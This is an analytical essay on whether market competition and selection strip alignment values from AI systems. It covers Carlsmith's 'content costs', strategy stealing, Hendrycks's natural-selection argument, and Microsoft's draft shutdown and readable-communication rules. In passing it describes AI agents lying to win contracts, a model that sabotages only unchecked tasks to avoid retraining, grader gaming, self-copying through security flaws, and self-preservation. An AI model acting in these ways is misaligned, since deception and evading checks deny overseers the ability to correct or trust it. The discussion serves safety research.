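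By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. Alex Meinke of Apollo said OpenAI had limited the evaluation to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke had misrepresented the offer. According to Chen, the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with its transcripts and monitoring tools, and could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the access is too limited and expects Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. In that case, customers and regulators would still have no way to reward a developer whose models can be trusted when unobserved.

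## Costs that come from what the values require

Suppose a developer solves every engineering problem described so far. Its model scores as well as a rival without safety training, needs no extra computing power and never refuses a harmless request. The model still won't lie when lying would be profitable, so it may earn less than a rival that will.

In a July 2025 talk about whether goodness can compete, philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of alignment tax. One comes from the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue good values. For example, a company can easily count clicks and train a system to get more of them, but it can't easily measure whether the system does people any good. The other comes from what the values require, and Carlsmith argues that it would remain even if researchers eliminated the first.

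Alignment has implementation costs, which come from getting values into a system, keeping them there and consulting them, and content costs, which are whatever the system gives up by doing what its values require. Refusals can involve both. Refusing to explain how to stop a Python process is an implementation cost, because no sensible value requires it. Refusing to help someone build a weapon is a content cost, though probably a small one, since few customers would pay for such help and the law often forbids it.

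### A contract lost to a liar

Two AI agents bid for a software contract. They program equally well, but only one is willing to deceive. The customer wants the program in six weeks, and both agents expect to need eight. The honest agent says eight and loses. The other promises six, wins the contract and later invents an excuse for the delay.

The content cost of a decision is the gain from the best option available minus the gain from the best option that the value permits. If a false promise is certain to win a $100,000 contract and the best honest offer has a 30% chance of winning it, honesty costs $70,000 on average. If the honest offer is also certain to win, honesty costs nothing.

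Engineers can therefore lower the content cost by finding better honest offers. For example, the agent could offer to deliver the most important features in six weeks and the rest in eight. Making the agent faster helps less, because the rival can become faster too.

Suppose the deceptive agent wins 50 contracts in each round. The made-up figures below show how many the honest agent might win from similar customers. At first it loses four contracts because its price includes the cost of training it to be honest and checking that it is, and six because it won't make false promises.

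| Version of the honest agent | Contracts won | Lost to implementation | Lost to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| With cheaper training and checking | 44 | 0 | 6 |
| With better honest offers as well | 48 | 0 | 2 |

If each type of agent grows in proportion to the contracts it wins, the selection coefficient falls from about 0.22 to 0.04, and the ratio of honest to deceptive agents halves every 17 rounds instead of every three. This is a large improvement, but the last two customers still prefer a false promise to any honest offer the agent could make.

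The developer could win those customers by changing the value, for example by teaching the agent that an optimistic estimate doesn't count as a lie. The agent might still pass a test for false statements of fact, so the change could look like another engineering improvement. But the cost would have fallen because the agent had become less honest, as with the *marR* bacteria that grew faster by losing their resistance.

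Customers can also lower the content cost by checking how often each agent has met its deadlines. False promises will then win fewer contracts, with no change to the honest agent. When a member of Carlsmith's audience said that markets can reward goodness, Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy people's preferences only to the extent that those people have money. Here the customers do have money, and they would rather not be misled. But the content cost can also rise. If agents become more persuasive and customers don't become harder to fool, an agent that refuses to lie will lose more contracts.

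### Copying a rival's strategy

An argument about games gives one reason to expect small content costs. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark of their own never hurts a player. If the second player had a strategy that was sure to win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

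In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applies a similar idea to AI. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain about as much influence. This influence has to be flexible, so that the group can later use it for whatever it wants.

Carlsmith illustrates the idea with someone who wants to maximise happiness and a rival that wants only to make paper clips. Both need resources first and can gather them in the same way. They need to behave differently only at the end, when one creates happiness and the other makes paper clips. The good values have no content cost during the competition because they don't affect how their holder competes.

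Christiano meant this as an assumption for other arguments and didn't claim to have established it. In the comments on his post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objected that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. An AI system that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, which a rival system can exploit. Christiano replied that he imagined a user asking the system to make money and to keep the user in control of it, rather than giving detailed orders such as to start a car company. The system would use its own knowledge of which resources are worth having.

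This reply works best if people set only broad goals. If they also want to approve individual decisions, a rival that needs no approval can act sooner.

The two also disagreed about how much a single loss matters. Christiano thought that people who care less about the distant future might give unaligned systems a one-time advantage in shaping it, but that competition would otherwise go on as before. Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could lose much of the universe's potential value. Both points can be true. Suppose two sides start with equal resources and one of them loses a fifth of its resources once. Its share of the total falls from 50% to 44% and stays there. If it lost a fifth in every round, its share would be about 10% after ten rounds. A one-time loss doesn't eliminate a value, but six percentage points of all resources may still be a lot to lose.

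### Expanding first and spending later

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, made a more concrete argument in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations starting to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Locusts seem bound to win because they spend nothing on welfare.

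Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians can put off using their resources to create good lives until they have expanded, at nearly full speed, to the most distant galaxies they can reach. During the expansion, their values add almost no burden beyond the instructions their spacecraft carry for later.

Shulman estimated how much instructions to promote welfare later would slow the Eudaimonians down. The fastest colonists would probably be self-replicating probes, which land, copy themselves and send the copies onward. Each probe would need an AI system and technical and astronomical data, perhaps many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instructions might add one part in a billion to this data. Since the rest of the probe could weigh orders of magnitude more than its data storage, they might slow it by only one part in a trillion. In the time the Locusts took to travel 10 billion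 light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year. Shulman thought that chance differences, such as the distances between stars, would matter far more.

Even a disadvantage this small would be decisive if there were always more empty space to claim. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts could surround them. But the universe is expanding, which puts everything beyond a few billion light years out of reach. A cost floor eliminates a value only if the competition lasts long enough for the disadvantage to add up, and in Shulman's case the race ends before that happens.

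One reader agreed but said the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

The value also has to persist while the probes are expanding. It barely affects what they do during that time, so competition doesn't preserve it. Shulman expected error-correcting codes to keep the instructions intact, because probes can compare several copies of a file and repair any differences. That is plausible for a fixed file but less plausible for today's AI models, because later training can weaken their values.

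Many values don't allow delay. By Shulman's reasoning, the aligned systems in Lo and Zhao's model could bring their cost, c, close to zero by reinvesting everything now and serving people later, but that wouldn't help someone in need this year. People also couldn't tell a patient aligned system from a selfish one by its behaviour, so the aligned system would lose the help after failures that lets alignment persist in the model.

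### Where copying fails

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, mostly because some values affect how an agent competes as well as what it does after winning.

The clearest case is a rule against certain means, such as lying, cheating or stealing. A rival willing to do these things can use every honest strategy and many dishonest ones. AI researcher Dan Hendrycks expects competition to leave AI systems with only weak rules of this kind.

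An agent without any absolute rules can also be at a competitive disadvantage if the winning strategy itself causes harm. Carlsmith's examples are strategies that involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. An agent that wants to prevent suffering can't copy a strategy that involves it without causing some. People sometimes reply that liberal societies have competed well over the past hundred years, but Carlsmith considers the societies of that period a small sample of the political systems that might exist.

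Good values may also require a group to protect vulnerable people, whom a rival can ignore. The share of resources this takes could shrink without any change in the group's values. Suppose protection takes 1% of the group's resources at first, those resources double every ten rounds, and the people's needs stay the same. The share then halves every ten rounds. Under the earlier halving formula, a group that starts with half of all resources would still have about 46% in the long run. The calculation fails if the people's needs grow as fast as the economy, or if rivals can threaten the people to extract concessions.

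Another of Carlsmith's examples is spending to prevent value drift, the gradual change of an agent's goals. A developer that wants each new model to keep its predecessor's values has to test for them and may have to delay a release. A rival that doesn't care what its successors value can skip this. Most of this spending is an implementation cost because it goes toward keeping values in place, and cheaper tests could make it very small. Carlsmith adds that less cautious agents may gain an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. Better tools can speed up careful thought, but a rival that skips it may still act first.

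Carlsmith thinks the hardest case is rivals that want only growth. He calls them locusts, Shulman's name for them, and imagines them burning most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Over 10 billion light years, a 1% speed advantage would amount to 100 million light years, compared with the hundredth of a light year in Shulman's estimate. A paper-clip maker wouldn't want to burn the galaxy either, because it needs the material.

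Shulman had expected the Eudaimonians to burn resources too, as long as they gained more than they wasted, and to stop as the reachable universe filled up. This might preserve their share, but it would leave less for both sides to divide. A value can therefore survive competition and still be realized much less than it would have been without competition.

A rival that values growth for its own sake has no reason to accept limits on it, so agreements can't solve this problem in the way they might solve an arms race between two countries that would both prefer smaller arsenals. Carlsmith suggests that people might have to keep such rivals from arising or gaining power, but he worries that the control this requires could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

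He also concedes that he is free to choose the rival. Strategy stealing fails in his sense if any possible set of values has an advantage over good ones, even a set that real competition may never produce. A selfish rival that also had a rule against lying would have no advantage over an honest agent in that respect. But he does see a pressure towards growth for its own sake, because an agent that starts to value power and resources in themselves may compete better.

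### A cost accepted on purpose

Developers sometimes choose to accept that a model's values will keep it from finishing some tasks. For example, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft rulebook for the company's own models that appeared in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task if finishing it would break one of the rules, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

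Many of these rules concern human control. Models must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) explains. They may not give themselves more access, get around restrictions or continue working alone after their authorisation expires. Businesses and users can customise much of the models' behaviour but can't override these requirements.

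Suppose an agent is updating a company's records overnight, and its authorisation expires with a tenth of the work left. The draft requires it to stop, while a rival without the rule would finish. Engineers could make this rarer by teaching the agent to estimate how long a job will take and ask for enough time in advance. But unexpected delays will still happen when nobody is awake to extend the authorisation, and the customer will find the job unfinished in the morning.

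The draft also forbids communication that people can't readily understand, whether in a model's written reasoning or in its messages to other AI systems. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the purpose is to let researchers or automated systems monitor how the models work. Microsoft's models would have to give up any speed they could gain by communicating in a private code. Engineers could shorten readable messages, but only as far as people could still follow them.

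InfoCom adds that Microsoft accepts a possible loss of generality, autonomy or capability. The size of any loss is unknown because the company hasn't trained its current models on the draft rules. It plans to revise the rules after a public consultation and use them to guide development from 2027. One of the consultation's questions is how AI can keep advancing under the necessary safety constraints.

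Customers may press for narrower rules. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft expects some authorised organisations, in fields such as national security and defensive cybersecurity, to need capabilities that ordinary settings don't allow. An exemption may be justified, but it could lower the alignment tax only by changing the value.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI treats any violation as a failure, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. If Microsoft also rewards its models by this standard in training, the value is more likely to survive training, but a customer who cares only about finished work could still prefer a less scrupulous rival.

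Other companies could reduce that disadvantage by adopting the same rule. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called for coordination among AI labs after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. If every lab's models had to stop in the same circumstances, they would all complete fewer tasks, but no lab would lose customers to another because of the rule. If even one competitive lab didn't adopt the rule, the others would be at a disadvantage again.

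### Which values have a cost floor

Whether a value has a minimum cost depends on when it affects an agent's behaviour and whether a rival can gain by ignoring it. The table assumes that the rival has equally good engineers but doesn't hold the value.

| What the value requires | What remains after perfect engineering |
|---|---|
| Using resources well after the competition | Almost nothing, if the spending can wait |
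| Meeting people's fixed needs now | A cost that shrinks as total resources grow |
| Checking that successors keep the value | Almost nothing, if checking becomes cheap and fast |
| Never deceiving customers | A floor, as long as some lies pay better than any honest offer |
| Waiting for human approval | A floor that can rise as AI becomes faster |

Waiting for human approval can take up a larger share of a task's time as AI systems get faster, because people don't speed up with them. If a task takes a system 100 hours and approval takes one hour, waiting adds 1%. If a later system does the same task in one hour, waiting doubles the total time. The developer can have the system ask for approval less often, but beyond some point this gives people less control.

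A developer could estimate how far the content cost of a rule such as honesty can be reduced by giving the same simulated decisions to a model with the rule and a copy without it. Wherever the copy gains by breaking the rule, engineers can look for a permitted option that does equally well. The gains they can't match are the remaining content cost, which will change when customers get better at catching lies or rivals get better at telling them.

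## Whether falling costs defeat the argument that selection removes values

A rule against lying may always lose an AI system some business, while an instruction to use resources well in the distant future may put it at almost no disadvantage. The argument that competition eliminates disadvantageous values doesn't distinguish between these cases. How much of the argument still holds when a disadvantage shrinks depends on which of its steps require the disadvantage to last.

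### The argument in steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He worried that evolution among advanced minds might favour agents without humour, love, art or play, because agents that did nothing but work would multiply faster. As a remedy, he proposed a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order that could restrain such competition.

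Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to AI agents working for companies and armies.

1. AI agents vary in their goals and in the limits they observe, partly because users adapt them to different jobs.
2. New agents inherit much from earlier ones. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments.
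3. Some agents succeed more than others, so people copy and adopt them more often.
4. Agents with weaker moral constraints tend to do better because they have more options. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can do, and sometimes something more profitable.
5. AI generations can be very short, so even a small advantage has time to add up.
6. The most influential agents will therefore be selfish ones with weak moral constraints.

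The first three steps are the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which don't mention genes. Hendrycks thinks AI clearly meets them and that only the strength of selection is in doubt. He expects strong selection if AI systems adapt quickly, vary widely and face intense competition.

"Selfish" here describes what an agent does, not what it wants. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, because doing so reduces human control.

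### The missing step

Step 4 shows at most that a constraint is costly now, but step 6 follows only if the cost lasts. In the earlier model, a value survives if its cost falls towards zero fast enough.

Short generations don't fill this gap, because they can speed up reductions in a value's cost as well as the value's removal. The table assumes that 99% of systems start with a value and that its cost starts at 0.2 per generation.

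| Generations per year | Time for the cost to halve | Final share with the value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ten generations | 85% |
| 40 | Ten generations | 85% |
| 4 | One year | 97% |
| 40 | One year | 0.1% |

If the work of lowering a value's cost speeds up along with everything else, faster generations only bring the same result sooner. But the value is much more likely to be lost if that work still depends on people who need a year to halve the cost, because more rounds of selection then happen before the cost falls.

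The biologist Viktor Müller and his colleagues expect AI evolution to be unusually fast. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that AI systems could pass on acquired traits and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Luc Steels, one of the researchers, calls the potential speed "deeply alarming". But a system that can redesign itself can also look for ways to keep a value with less of a competitive disadvantage, if that is its goal or its developer's.

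A change to a system also counts as a generation only if some systems then become more common and others less common. Hendrycks imagines AI systems changing their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. If their customers sign yearly contracts, nearly all of those changes happen between rounds of market competition. That leaves a lot of time for repair, but also for a change that removes the value.

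Step 4 is strongest for content costs, which better engineering can't always remove. Suppose one deal in 1,000 offers a chance to break the law for $10,000, with a 20% risk of a $40,000 fine. Breaking the law gains $2,000 on average, or $2 per deal across all 1,000. If an ordinary deal earns $1,000, obeying the law costs about 0.2% of earnings per round. Law-abiding agents would fall from 99% of the population to half after about 2,300 rounds, which would take about 575 years at four rounds a year or just over six years at one round a day.

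Better policing could eliminate this cost, but no improvement in training would. Once the risk of a fine exceeds 25%, the crime loses money on average, and an agent willing to commit crimes does better only if it can tell which ones are still profitable.

### Removal can be as easy as repair

Streptomycin-resistant bacteria rarely revert, but a developer can remove a value simply by skipping the training that produced it.

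Suppose a value lowers a model's score by 5 points. Engineers could recover 4 points in three months while keeping the value, or all 5 in a day by removing it. A developer who cares only about the score will remove it. The bacterial experiments therefore give little reason to expect AI values to survive on their own.

However, once engineers have recovered the 4 points, removing the value gains only 1 more, and a small risk of lawsuits or lost customers may be enough to prevent it. Before the repair, the same risk would have had to outweigh a gain of 5 points. Easy removal is therefore probably most dangerous early on, when the alignment tax is high and nobody has found a good repair.

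### Developers choose on purpose

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as selection in the wild, which tends to produce selfish animals. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or not letting them reproduce. AI developers likewise decide which systems to release and which to abandon. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, but add that it doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

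Hendrycks anticipates this objection. He argues that competition limits what developers can choose, so a developer who picks the most competitive system is carrying out natural selection. A developer who picks a less selfish system may lose to one who picks a more selfish system.

Both sides can cite other technologies. Boudry and Friederich note that flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers care about crashes and regulators set strict standards. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that price competition would erode its standards.

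The nuclear case is less reassuring than it looks. Boudry and Friederich mention analysts who think excessive safety rules have held the industry back. If those analysts are right, regulation preserved a costly trait within the industry while the industry lost ground to other energy sources. In AI, a rule that covers only some competitors can likewise preserve a costly trait among them while they lose ground to the rest.

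Foresight also doesn't protect a value that customers dislike. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), people select AI for usefulness, which favours systems that flatter their users over systems that try to dominate them. That is a good reason to doubt that the market selects for power-seeking, but honesty can still disappear if users prefer flattery.

Breeders can also misjudge what they are breeding. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. For example, if a model breaks a rule once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a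 90% chance of finding nothing. The same model would break the rule about 100 times a day if it performed ten million tasks daily.

Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also argues that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving people, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception works. But deployment can affect later training, as it did when OpenAI used ChatGPT users' ratings as a reward. And dogs don't know the breeder's criteria, whereas o3's behaviour came to depend more on what its grader supposedly rewarded.

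Boudry and Friederich think explanations based on deception risk being circular, since a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness. This is a fair reply to the claim that selection produces a secret wish for power, but it doesn't apply to a value that weakens wherever nobody checks, because that weakening requires no hidden motive.

If AI systems began to reproduce without human control, developers could no longer reject copies that had lost a value. Boudry and Friederich agree that this would be dangerous, but they disagree with Müller and colleagues about how close it is. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which models copied themselves onto other machines by exploiting security flaws, while Boudry regards today's systems as fully domesticated. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds so that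 regulators can tell when a system's ability to evolve calls for controls.

### Companies copy each other

A bacterium passes a compensatory mutation mainly to its descendants, but AI companies can adopt improvements from their rivals. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when innovations spread this way, because success is no longer confined to separate lineages.

Copying can make repair much faster. Suppose ten developers have the same value, and each has a 5% chance per round of finding a repair that eliminates its cost. A developer working alone waits 20 rounds on average. If the first to succeed shares the repair, they all wait about 2.5 rounds on average. At a cost of 0.2 per round, carriers would fall from 99% of the population to about 64% after 20 rounds, but only to about 98% after 2.5.

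Removing a value can spread among developers as fast as a repair that reduces the disadvantage of keeping it. If one developer drops the value and gains customers, the others can do the same in the next round. Which change comes first therefore matters a great deal, because developers that already have a complete repair gain nothing by dropping the value, and those that have already dropped it have no use for the repair.

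Hendrycks's own examples include both outcomes. He describes web browsers as evolving weekly, partly by fixing security flaws, and notes that Microsoft eventually made its Edge browser faster and more secure by adopting the technology behind its rival Chrome.

AI, by contrast, lost most of its early transparency. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The field then adopted systems that learned for themselves. These became far more capable, but their developers could no longer fully explain the systems' decisions. Nobody found a way to make the transparent programs competitive, so staying transparent meant giving up more performance as the other systems improved. This is probably the best historical evidence for Hendrycks's argument.

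### A few developers and a few generations

Selection works reliably only in large populations. In small ones, a disadvantaged trait can win by luck. Suppose that in each round every developer models its next system on one from the previous round, picked at random but with better odds for the more successful. A standard formula from population genetics gives the chance that a costly value eventually spreads to all of them:

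(e^(2Nsp) − 1) / (e^(2Ns) − 1)

where N is the number of developers, s is the cost and p is the share that starts with the value. With ten developers, half of which have a value that costs 0.02, the chance is 45%. It would be 50% if the value were free. With 100 developers it falls to 12%, and with 1,000 to about one in 500 million.

If only a handful of companies matter, a small alignment tax may affect the outcome less than a change of management or a lucky discovery. There may also be too few generations for a small tax to matter. At Lo and Zhao's pace of three months to a year per generation, a decade has only 10 to 40 generations. A value that starts in half of all systems and has a cost of 0.02 would still be in 45% of them after 10 generations and 31% after 40.

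Luck doesn't protect values, though, because with ten developers, even a value that carries no competitive disadvantage has a 50% chance of disappearing in this example. The number of companies may also be the wrong measure of population size, since each company can run many versions of a model and its customers can adapt them further. Hendrycks expects a large and varied population of agents, which would make selection more reliable.

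### Rivals that never had the value

The most serious difference from most of the flask experiments is that some AI systems never had the value. But a rival without it still has to compete in other ways. If a model loses 5% of its customers because it is honest, and its dishonest rival loses 10% because it writes worse software, the honest model gains ground. Honesty then spreads because it comes with better software. But the rival can learn to write equally good software without becoming honest. Once it does, only the 5% loss remains, and the honest developer needs to have reduced it by then.

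A lead in capability can therefore give a developer time to reduce the alignment tax, much as an antibiotic gives resistant bacteria time to reduce the cost of resistance. That time is limited unless the developer keeps finding improvements that its rivals can't quickly copy.

### Free values and cheap harmful goals

Reducing a value's cost to zero stops selection against it but doesn't create selection for it. The value can still disappear through carelessness, so someone has to keep checking for it. If 1% of the systems that have the value lose it at each release and none regain it, only 37% of them still have it after 100 releases. If developers also restore it in 3% of the systems without it at each release, the share settles at 75%.

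Falling costs would preserve bad goals as well as good ones. Hendrycks doubts the familiar story of an AI that takes over the world to make paper clips, because such an obsession would put it at a disadvantage against agents without one. But if an honest agent can learn to compete while giving up almost none of its values, so can the paper-clip maker.

Punishment doesn't necessarily remove harmful goals. Hendrycks points out that human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because people who would otherwise misbehave restrain themselves when they might be caught. Suppose a harmful goal leads a model to sabotage one task in 100, and its developer retrains it whenever a check finds sabotage. A variant that sabotages only unchecked tasks keeps the goal and avoids retraining, much as a compensatory mutation lets bacteria stay resistant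 to an antibiotic while growing faster than they otherwise would.

Some harmful tendencies may even be useful to the system that has them. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead", meaning that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. The essay treats this argument as more contestable than the one from natural selection, but if Russell is right, self-preservation could spread without its cost falling.

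Hendrycks also predicts "fitness convergence", in which AI systems that can edit their own values come to value only their own spread, because caring about anything else would be a handicap. This follows only if other goals remain a handicap, and Shulman's argument about delay gives reason to doubt that they would. Bostrom's hard-working agents would have a lasting advantage over agents that insist on enjoying life now, but a much smaller one over agents willing to wait.

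### The revised argument

With the missing step added, the selection argument becomes conditional.

1. AI systems differ in their values, inherit them and succeed unequally.
2. In each round, a value has a cost, c, and may bring a reward, b, from customers, courts or regulators. Selection works against the value when c is greater than b.
3. Some changes to AI systems lower c. Others remove or weaken the value.
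4. If c has a floor that stays above b, selection removes the value, provided the competition lasts long enough.
5. Selection also removes the value if removal outpaces repair and nothing rewards keeping it.
6. If neither condition holds, selection need not remove the value, although chance or careless training still might.

If the cost falls towards zero too slowly, the case belongs under step 5, because the value is lost even though repair never stops.

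Hendrycks's conclusion still follows for a rule against profitable crimes that nobody detects, because the cost of obeying it can't fall below the forgone profit and no reward offsets that cost. It doesn't follow for a refusal that requires 1% more computing power, when customers or courts would punish a developer for dropping it. To predict that competition will eliminate a particular value, someone would have to show more than variation, inheritance and unequal success. They would also have to estimate the value's lowest achievable cost, or compare how quickly developers are lowering that cost with how quickly they are removing the value.
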